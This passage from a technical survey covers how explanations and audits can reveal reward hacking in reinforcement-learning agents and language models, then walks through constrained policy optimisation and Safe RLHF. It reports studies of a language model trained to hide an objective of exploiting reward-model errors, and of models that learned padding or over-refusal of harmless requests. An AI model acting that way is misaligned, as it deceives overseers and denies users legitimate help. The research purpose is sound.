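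A model produces each token from all the tokens before it, so reasoning written before an answer is part of the input that leads to the answer. Researchers can test how much the reasoning matters by editing a step and letting the model continue from there. If the agent's notes gave the wrong expected output for one test and its code then returned that wrong output, the code depended on the notes. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards can't have influenced the answer, although it may still be correct. Both the reasoning and the later explanation can omit what drove the model's behaviour or give reasons that played no part in it.

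## Whether explanations reveal an exploited reward

An explanation exposes an exploited reward only if its reader can tell what the policy is pursuing and that the designers wanted something else. Even a faithful explanation may not make both clear. For example, the reward components of the car on the motorway ramp left out the waiting drivers.

Only experiments with people can settle whether readers succeed, and such experiments are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study.

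### Guessing an agent's goal

User studies often ask people to rate an explanation or to predict the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that ratings measure opinions, and that a single action is weak evidence of what an agent is working towards over thousands of steps. They propose training several agents in the same environment on different rewards, showing people an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asking which goal it has.

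Towers and colleagues ran this test with 100 people and the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat ghosts for a short time. One agent earned a point for each dot it ate, and a second earned a point for each energy pill or ghost. A third earned half a point for every step it stayed alive, and a fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly. The fourth agent is the closest example of an exploited reward, because no ordinary player would want that behaviour.

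For each question, participants saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour at one moment in the game and chose among the four goals. The explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing its next action, or a saliency map for that action. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation, which made 400 answers per type. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

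| Explanation | Correct (per cent) | Confident or very confident answers | Correct among those (per cent) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training episode | 53.0 | 271 | 57 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9 | 180 | 37 | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7 | 220 | 28 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 188 | 24 | 3.23 |

With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right. With the other explanations, between 5 and 9 participants did, and about 5 would do so by guessing.

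Even from the videos, participants often could not tell that one agent was trying to die. Of 100 answers about this agent, 45 were correct, 28 were pills and ghosts, and 21 were survival. Participants chose from a list of four answers that included the right one, and a developer investigating a real policy has no such list.

The reward forecasts did better than guessing mainly because of this agent. People identified its goal 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the other three goals. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign alone. That clue would not help with an exploited proxy, because the forecasts for a policy that exploits its reward would show plenty of positive reward.

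Each of the four goals was the right answer 100 times, but people who read a description of the next action chose survival 144 times, dots 111, losing a life 86, and pills and ghosts 59. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was acting sensibly, though they say this needs more research. If they are right, the same preference would make people slow to recognise an exploit.

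With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent whose goal was to die, people most often answered that it was trained to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that influence the network differ from those that people expect to matter for a given goal. The result also fits the argument by Atrey and colleagues, who moved the tunnel in Breakout, that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. The Ms. Pac-Man participants saw one map at a time and couldn't test the hypothesis it suggested.

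Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 48 answers that participants gave with the highest confidence after reading a description of the next action, only 21 per cent were correct. Participants also said they understood these descriptions almost as well as the videos. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest rating for understanding, even though their answers with the forecasts were the second most accurate. A developer who chose between explanations by asking users which they understood could easily pick one that gives them almost no information about the goal.

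The study has no group that only watched the agent play, so it can't show whether the similar training episodes helped because the program chose them well or because people saw the agent in action. Towers and colleagues also regret asking only four questions per method and not checking participants' attention after the start. Some participants reported that the survey or the explanations confused them. The agents sometimes did poorly at the goals they were trained to pursue, which could make a correct explanation look wrong. The participants were members of the public, and developers might do better.

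### Testing a suspicion

A person who suspects a particular fault needs to see the cases that would confirm or refute it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for finding them. The user chooses from menus how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between, and the tool searches recordings of the agent for matching clips.

They tested the tool with 13 graduate students and a simulated car on a multi-lane motorway. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to hit other cars. Eight students could search for clips with the tool, and the other five watched a fixed series of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the method that selects moments by their importance score. Everyone first watched two clips that contained the fault, learned that the car was trying to hit other cars, and proposed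 what might trigger this behaviour.

At that point, four of the five students in the fixed-clip group had listed the exact trigger, compared with two of the eight who would use queries. After the students had used their tools, only one of the five gave the exact trigger as a final answer, compared with four of the eight. Three people in the fixed-clip group had replaced the correct hypothesis with a broader one that was only partly right. One participant in this group complained that even a hundred more clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because the task was to refute a hypothesis.

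The query tool let students test their explanations of the fault and rule out wrong ones. One student asked for clips that began with the car in lane 2 above another car, then for clips with the car above another in any lane, and then for clips with the car in lane 2, whether or not it was above another. Only the combination produced the fault consistently. The groups were far too small, and differed too much beforehand, for their final scores to prove much, but this student's tests show why queries could help.

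An earlier task in the same study required students to discover more for themselves. They did not know how another agent's behaviour changed, and had to identify the trigger from four options. All eight students with the query tool succeeded, but here too the answer was among the few options they were given.

The menus offer about 30,000 queries, all built from lanes and positions relative to other cars. Participants in a separate usability study also wanted to ask about speed and distance. For the car on the ramp, users could search for long waits only if an expert had already added waiting time to the menus. The tool also finds only behaviour that appears in its recordings, so it would miss an exploit too rare to appear in them.

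### Noticing that an update made things worse

Developers who revise a reward or retrain a policy need to know whether the new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell. Their agent collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Blue balls were worth 4 points, green 2 and red −2. In each of five rounds, participants corrected some of the agent's actions. The program then proposed the policy that best agreed with their corrections, chosen from a set trained in advance, but this policy could be worse than the current one.

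Some participants compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected. Others compared them on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and had to accept every update. The analysis covered 280 people.

When an update had lowered the average score over 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference preferred the better policy 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected preferred it only 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. An update chosen to fit corrections on one board can look good there and do badly elsewhere, so an accurate demonstration on that board can still mislead. But people found the two kinds of demonstration about equally satisfactory, with average ratings of 4.90 and 4.98.

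The result supports showing people where two policies differ, but the program used the true reward to find those places, and designers who face an exploited proxy don't have it. If they selected boards by the proxy instead, the demonstration might well show the exploit, since the proxy return rises most there, but the exploit would score as an improvement. People would have to recognise the problem from the behaviour itself. The participants in this study were well placed to do so because they had learned exactly how many points each ball was worth. Designers could also select boards on which the two policies act differently, which requires no reward, but Solomon and colleagues didn't test this.

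### Estimating risk separately from reward

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) learns to estimate a policy's expected number of safety violations, such as collisions, in addition to the usual estimate of its expected reward. It then groups similar states and draws a graph of how the policy moves between the groups, labelled with both estimates.

They tested the graph with 270 people and a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. An attacker forced the agent to take harmful actions in risky states, and in some cases a safety mechanism protected it. Each participant saw the estimates for individual states, the graph, or the graph with the estimates added. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why it acted as it did and whether it would succeed, and then judged which of two agents was safer.

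| Explanation | Correct on unprotected agents (per cent) | Correct on protected agents (per cent) | Chose the safer agent (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| Graph only | 60.4 | 73.7 | 84.4 |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4 | 77.4 | 81.1 |

The last column averages the results for three different safety mechanisms. The graph helped, but adding the risk estimates made no difference for unprotected agents, whose behaviour most needed explaining. Participants' choice of the safer agent is also weak evidence that any of the explanations helped, because they had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and a protected one succeeded.

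The graphs were not very faithful either. They predicted the agent's action correctly 63 per cent of the time without an attack and between 32 and 43 per cent in the other conditions. The paper's introduction mentions an error of less than 33.5 per cent in estimating risk, but only one of the five agents had an error that low. The error for the others ranged from 43 to 63 per cent.

Shefin and colleagues also used the method to find and patch weaknesses. They located the states with the highest estimated risk and forced harmful actions in half of them, which reduced the agent's safety by about 72 per cent. They then added a mechanism that replaces an action when its estimated risk is too high, and safety improved considerably. They did this themselves, so the study doesn't show that the explanations would enable other people to do it. The method also needs a cost defined in advance, so, like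 reward decomposition, it misses any harm that the cost doesn't include.

### Reconstructing what a language model was trained to want

Language models produce too many kinds of output for anyone to review in a few clips. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward itself by comparing a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the reference model, and train a network to score the answers and pick out the trained model's. An answer's probability of being the trained model's is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five scores. If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the others each score 0, its probability is e²/(e² + 4), or about 65 per cent.

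The best possible scores are ln(trained/reference) plus a constant for each prompt. If training has reached the optimum of the usual objective with a KL penalty, these scores equal the proxy reward divided by β, again up to a constant. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, training raised the exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.874, so the method would give the exploit a score of ln 874, or 6.8. The plain and better answers would score −2.2 and −1.2. Compared with the plain answer, the better answer would therefore score 1 point more and the exploit 9 points more, the same differences as under the proxy.

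The reconstruction reproduces the proxy's mistake. It shows that training strongly favoured the third response, but someone still has to recognise that response as an exploit. If training stopped far from the optimum, the scores describe how the model's behaviour changed, which may not match the reward it was trained on.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on models based on Llama-2-7B and trained with five known reward models. Their abstract gives a correlation of 0.89 with the original reward. For the ranking of answers, the five correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards also agreed on about 91 per cent of the answers in the top tenth, which matters because exploits tend to score highly. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models in 46 to 49 per cent of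 comparisons, so the two were nearly indistinguishable.

### Separating exploits from legitimate reward

Beigi and colleagues make the reconstructed reward readable by applying a sparse autoencoder to the scoring network's last internal layer. The final score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so each feature contributes a specific number of points. For example, an answer might earn 1.5 points for addressing the question, 0.8 for restating it and 0.4 for adding caveats.

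The program then needs examples of the exploit. For each feature, it computes

(average contribution in the exploit examples − average contribution in ordinary answers) / standard deviation in ordinary answers

and flags the feature if the result exceeds 2 and the feature adds to the reward in the exploit examples. Suppose restating the question contributes 0.2 points in ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.8 points in the exploit examples. The result is 3, so the program flags it. A feature for addressing the question that contributes 1.5 points in both sets gets 0 and stays.

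The program flagged 22 features in a model that had learned to write long answers. GPT-4o read the passages where each feature was strongest and proposed labels, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, the program flagged 19 features, which covered refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety.

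The abstract also gives a precision above 90 per cent, which would mean that more than nine in ten flagged items were real exploits, but the results tables contain no such figure. In the tables, a randomly chosen exploit scored higher on the flagged features than a randomly chosen ordinary answer 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Precision averaged over all possible thresholds was between 0.78 and 0.84. The flagged features still detected exploits better than the proxy reward (68 to 72 per cent) and simple rules such as answer length (58 to 79 per cent).

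Beigi and colleagues tried four ways of using the flagged features to repair a model. The simplest continues reinforcement learning with only the rest of the reward. The second subtracts a penalty for the flagged features, and the third limits their average contribution, using a weight that adjusts automatically during training. The fourth uses no reinforcement learning. It samples 16 answers per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one that scores best after the penalty. The table compares these methods on an artificial task with a known true reward, on the model that wrote long answers and on the model that refused too often.

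| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Win rate at equal length (per cent) | Harmless requests refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2 | 16.8 |
| Remaining reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
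| Flagged features limited | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8 | 11.5 |

All four repairs beat the general penalties on every measure in the table. Penalising the flagged features did not lower the model's refusal rate on harmful requests, which was 89.8 per cent before and 91.2 per cent after. However, the repairs had an advantage over a KL penalty because they used examples of the exploits they were meant to remove. Beigi and colleagues estimate that the method needs roughly 100 to 500 such examples, and acknowledge that this limits it when nobody has anticipated the exploit.

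### Auditing a model without knowing the exploit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave investigators a problem closer to the one developers face. The researchers first trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

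Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not find it.

This is the best evidence here that investigators can uncover an exploited reward that nobody has described to them. However, the training data contained documents that described the supposed errors in plain language, so a team that found these documents had a large part of the answer. If a model discovers an exploit by trial and error during reinforcement learning, there may be no such documents. The teams also knew they were taking part in an audit, whereas a developer has to decide whether to audit a model that looks ordinary.

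### How much the investigators already knew

These studies answer different questions, and most of them gave the investigators something that a developer facing an unknown exploit would lack.

| Study | Question | Help available in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Which goal does the agent pursue? | A list of four goals that included the right one |
| Amitai and colleagues | What triggers the fault? | A description of the fault and two clips of it |
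| Solomon and colleagues | Is the new policy better than the old one? | The true reward, which also selected the demonstrations |
| Shefin and colleagues | Where is the agent at risk, and which agent is safer? | A cost that counts the relevant harm |
| Beigi and colleagues | What did training reward, and which parts are exploits? | Examples of the exploit |
| Marks and colleagues | Does the model have a hidden objective, and what is it? | Training documents that described the exploited errors |

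Explanations are therefore most useful to people who already suspect a particular exploit and want to check for it or remove it. The reconstruction of Beigi and colleagues could also help with an exploit that nobody suspects, if developers left out the exploit examples. They could list the features that gained the most reward during training and ask whether anybody had wanted each one. A long list of caveats and repetitions would probably seem suspicious even to people who had never heard of length bias. Beigi and colleagues did not test this approach, and it would depend on a reader recognising the unwanted feature from its label.

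## How constrained policy optimisation works

Developers who know which behaviour they want to avoid can measure it separately from the reward and set a limit on it. This measure, called a cost, might be 1 for every collision, or the number of minutes that drivers wait on a ramp. Developers then train for the highest return among policies whose average cost stays within the limit. Beigi and colleagues did this in one of their repairs, which limited the average contribution of the flagged features.

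### Costs, limits and linear programming

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. For a cost function C and a limit d, the problem is to

maximise J(π, R) subject to J(π, C) ≤ d

where J(π, C) discounts and averages costs exactly as J(π, R) does rewards. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), published by Routledge, sets out the theory.

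Cost, like return, is linear in the occupancy measure. If the states and actions are finite and the environment is known, the problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The unknowns are the values μ(s, a), none of which may be negative:

maximise the sum over all pairs of μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

subject to the sum over all pairs of μ(s, a) × C(s, a) ≤ d

and, for every state s, the sum over actions of μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(start in s) + γ × the sum over all pairs (s′, a′) of μ(s′, a′) × P(s follows s′ and a′)

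The last condition rules out values of μ that no policy could produce, because every visit to s is either a start there or a transition from some state. Dividing the solution's μ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of taking a in s.

Some best policy always takes the same action in the same state when there are no constraints, but adding constraints may force the best policy to randomise. A linear programme with a solution has one at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of conditions. This programme has one condition per state and one per cost. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive unknown, so with K costs there can be at most K extra actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a policy never needs to randomise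 in more than K states when reward and cost are long-run averages. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for discounted totals.

### Honest work and an exploit

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between honest work, which has a proxy reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and an exploit, which has a proxy reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Its average cost must not exceed 0.1. If the agent exploits with probability p, its average reward is 1 + p and its average cost is p. The best policy within the limit therefore exploits 10 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 1.1, compared with 1 for always working honestly.

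The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a penalty, whose weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π, R) − λ × [J(π, C) − d], with λ ≥ 0

Solving the constrained problem is the same as maximising L against an opponent who picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. If the policy keeps within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the return.

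One can also reverse the order, by finding the best policy for each λ and then the λ that gives the lowest result. In the example,

L = 1 + p − λ(p − 0.1) = 1 + 0.1λ + (1 − λ)p

For λ below 1, the best choice is p = 1, which gives 2 − 0.9λ. For λ above 1, it is p = 0, which gives 1 + 0.1λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where the value is 1.1, the same as the constrained optimum. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that the two orders give the same value in general under suitable conditions. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the cost limit. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 would allow 0.1 more reward, or 1 unit of reward per unit of cost.

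No fixed penalty produces the 10 per cent policy reliably. A weight of 0.99 makes the agent exploit every time, and a weight of 1.01 makes it stop altogether. At exactly 1, every value of p gives the same penalised reward, so a 10 per cent policy scores no better than a 90 per cent one.

Real tasks usually have policies in between, but a fixed penalty can still be hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle wider than the area it was supposed to stay in. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high constraint costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The average return stayed above 75 per cent of its unpenalised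 value up to a weight of 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that some constrained problems have a best policy that no weighted sum of reward and cost would produce. Their method keeps adjusting the multiplier λ while the agent acts and gives the policy its current value as an input. Suppose the agent exploits whenever λ is below 1, and each choice changes λ by 0.1 × (cost − limit). An exploit then raises λ by 0.09 and honest work lowers it by 0.01, so the agent repeats a cycle of one exploit and nine honest choices.

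### Limits on averages and limits on every episode

Because exploiting increases reward, the best policy in the example exploits as often as the constraint allows. If each choice is a separate episode, one episode in ten contains an exploit. That rate may be acceptable for wear on a motor, which adds up gradually, but not for a fatal crash.

The same problem arises in longer episodes. With ten choices per episode, the policy that exploits at random on 10 per cent of its choices has an average cost of 1 per episode, but 26 per cent of its episodes cost 2 or more. If every episode had to cost at most 1, the best policy would exploit exactly once in each. It would earn the same average reward but would have to remember whether it had already exploited. If no episode could contain an exploit, the policy could do only honest work.

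*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) connects the two kinds of limit. Its method adds information to the state and penalises every episode that exceeds its limit. With an infinite penalty, the best policies give such episodes zero probability.

### Why the multiplier lags and oscillates

For large problems, nobody can write down the linear programme, so training adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn:

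1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and its average cost.
2. Change the policy slightly to raise J(π, R) − λ × J(π, C).
3. Replace λ with λ + α × [J(π, C) − d], or with zero if that is negative, where α sets the size of the step.

The multiplier is thus a running total of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognise this as integral control, which is prone to oscillation. Suppose that each update in the honest-work example changes p by a small multiple of 1 − λ, and λ by the same multiple of p − 0.1. Training starts with p = 0.15 and λ = 1. The cost is over the limit, so λ rises and p begins to fall. When p gets back to 0.1, λ has reached 1.05, so p keeps falling, to 0.05. By then λ is back at 1 and still falling, so p climbs back to 0.15 and the cycle repeats. The average cost over the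 cycle is 0.1, as required, but the policy is over the limit half the time.

In the equations that Stooke and colleagues analyse, the curvature of the reward and cost damps the cycle. In the example, the reward and cost are linear, so nothing damps it. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The first term alone would make each cycle in the example smaller than the last, because it raises the penalty as soon as p exceeds 0.1 and disappears when p returns to 0.1.

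The multiplier can also grow slowly at first. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence require it to change more slowly than the policy, so training may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step, makes this worse. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) updates the multiplier with Adam and notes that the first step is the same size however large the violation.

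A multiplier that rises too high can take a long time to come down. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) considers a policy that must be safe with probability 0.999. An early policy that is safe half the time adds 0.499 to the running total at each update. A perfectly safe policy subtracts only 0.001, so undoing one early update takes 499 updates, during which the policy stays too cautious. The remedy is to stop adding to the total while the violation is large.

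Recent methods mostly try to make the penalty respond sooner. *CSPO* (2026) adds a correction that grows with the current violation and vanishes when the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the update rule with a more responsive controller. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty as the policy approaches the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to learn a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network can make the oscillation worse, for instance by penalising safe states because they resemble nearby dangerous ones, so the method also adds an immediate correction.

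### Constrained Policy Optimization step by step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of keeping a running total that can lag behind. It is designed to keep every policy during training within the limit, whereas the alternating method guarantees this only for the final policy.

CPO predicts the return and cost of a policy before running it, using the advantage A(s, a). This is how much the return changes if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the current policy, rather than following the current policy from the start. The change in return between two policies depends on the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states it visits. There are no data on those states yet, so CPO averages over the states that the current policy visits. This estimate, called the surrogate objective,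 is accurate for small changes in the policy. A second surrogate estimates the change in cost in the same way.

Each update then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, πₖ, and record its states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate g, the gradient of the reward surrogate, and b, the gradient of the cost surrogate. Also calculate the excess c, the current cost minus the limit, which is negative if the policy is within the limit.
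3. Find the change in parameters, x, that maximises g · x while keeping c + b · x at or below zero and the average KL divergence from πₖ at or below δ.
4. If no change meets both conditions, take a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as much as the KL limit allows.
5. Test the change on the recorded data and shrink it until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are within their limits.

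Step 3 uses a linear approximation of the cost. If the current cost is 8 and the limit is 10, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 2. If the current cost is 13 and the KL limit allows a reduction of at most 2, no permitted update can bring the predicted cost down to 10, so CPO takes the recovery step. The region within δ of the current policy is called the trust region because the surrogates are reliable there.

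The KL limit also gives a bound on how far an update can exceed the cost limit. With cost as a plain discounted total, without the factor 1 − γ,

cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the cost can exceed the limit by at most 1.27. If each step costs at most 1, the highest possible total cost is 10, so the bound is informative. With γ = 0.99, the permitted excess rises to 140, but the highest possible total cost is only 100, so the bound is uninformative. The bound also assumes that the update with both surrogates is solved exactly, whereas the practical algorithm uses linear approximations and sampled data. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin to the cost, based on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

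Experiments compared CPO with the alternating method on simulated robots that had to run in a circle or gather objects. Both methods used the same kind of trust region. In the two simplest tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. The alternating method usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. In one task, the four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 updates, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

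Stooke and colleagues, who include Achiam, cite a later comparison on the Safety Gym tasks in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. These methods are also easier to add to existing training programs. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, includes a method that needs no multiplier. It maximises reward while the policy is within its limits and switches to reducing cost when it isn't.

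### A trust region is not a reference policy

CPO and RLHF both use the KL divergence, but CPO measures it from the current policy, which changes with every update, while RLHF measures it from a fixed reference policy.

Suppose a policy chooses its action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the mean by m changes the policy by m²/2 nats, so a limit of 0.01 nats allows a move of up to 0.14 per update. After 100 updates of this size in the same direction, all within the limit, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the policy is 100 nats from where it started.

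The trust region is set around the current policy, so it keeps the estimates accurate but doesn't keep the policy near trusted behaviour. If the cost function omits some harm, a long series of small updates can produce a policy that causes it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same trust region. A designer who wants the protection of a reference policy has to add a second KL term to keep the policy near it.

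### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) keeps the alternating method and puts the penalty inside the reward. The agent receives r − λc at each step and learns to predict the discounted total of this penalised reward. The algorithm updates the prediction fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the slower parts can be treated as fixed when updating the faster ones.

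The limit can apply to something other than a discounted total, such as an average over an episode or the probability of a crash. Training uses the discounted cost to update the policy and the designers' limit to update the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy within the limit if every policy that locally minimises the discounted cost also satisfies that limit. A robot that must use little torque, or turning force, meets this condition if training can always lead it to use none. The proof doesn't guarantee a high return.

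In six simulated robot tasks, the average torque had to stay below 25 per cent. The table compares the method with training without a penalty:

| Robot | Torque, no penalty (per cent) | Reward, no penalty | Torque, constrained (per cent) | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4 | 94 | 24.0 | 73 |
| Walker | 24.6 | 3,364 | 25.2 | 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5 | 2,611 | 26.0 | 1,139 |
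| Humanoid | 28.6 | 617 | 24.3 | 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8 | 2,990 | 26.7 | 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7 | 1,313 | 15.2 | 1,032 |

Three of the constrained robots ended 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points over the limit, and the ant ended well below it. The constrained method failed most clearly on the walker, where unpenalised training met the limit and earned nearly six times the reward. The walker's torque may have exceeded the limit earlier in training and driven up the multiplier, which would have steered the robot away from the better policy. Still, no fixed penalty that Tessler and colleagues tried worked across all six tasks. With a weight of 0.1, the half-cheetah's torque fell to 13.9 per cent but it earned no reward, while the humanoid's torque stayed at 28.5 per cent.

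### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the Lagrangian method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because the more helpful of two answers can also be the more harmful, as when it gives detailed help with a crime. People agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

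The helpfulness judgements train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness judgements train a cost model, which learns which of two responses is more harmful and whether each is harmful at all. To learn whether a response is harmful, it compares the response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero, so the Bradley–Terry model converts a response's cost into the probability that the response is harmful.

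Dai and colleagues first set the goal that every response should have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they instead limit the average cost, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, which meets the stricter limit even though one response in ten is harmful.

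The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ (new) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ change more slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by 0.083, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.0008. A model that has been safe for a long time could therefore become harmful again well before the penalty recovers.

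Safe RLHF also keeps a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model. The program divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to prevent a large multiplier from causing huge updates. It also splits the KL penalty between reward and cost so that the penalty's weight after the division doesn't depend on λ. The penalty removes the sudden jump in the honest-work example. With an ordinary KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 and a reference that chooses each option half the time, the best policy exploits 10 per cent of the time at λ = 1.22 and 12 per cent at λ = 1.20. However, each new round uses the previous round's model as its reference, so the final model can end up far from the original.

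The original model was Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On the evaluation prompts, people judged 53.08 per cent of its responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after three rounds of Safe RLHF. They also rated the final model as more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data between rounds. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

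The original goal was no harmful responses, but a limit on the average cost still allows some, as the 2.45 per cent shows. The program also has to estimate that average from a sample, so it may judge that the limit is met when it isn't. If 400 sampled responses have an average cost of −3.1 with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 0.2, and the average is only half a standard error below the limit of −3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit with one that must hold with high confidence.

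Among the other successors, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that handle images as well as text, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can avoid the failure in the honest-work example if it applies only to the part of the average cost above the limit. Any penalty weight above 1 then makes 10 per cent exploiting the best choice, because exploiting up to that limit carries no penalty and the penalty for each further exploit exceeds the reward it adds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

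## Whether constraints prevent reward hacking

Keeping a policy's average cost within its limit prevents reward hacking only if the cost rises when the policy exploits the proxy reward. Designers can write such a cost for an exploit they have already seen. It is less clear whether a constraint helps with an exploit they haven't seen, or whether a policy can exploit the cost as well.

### Requirements that are easier to state as limits

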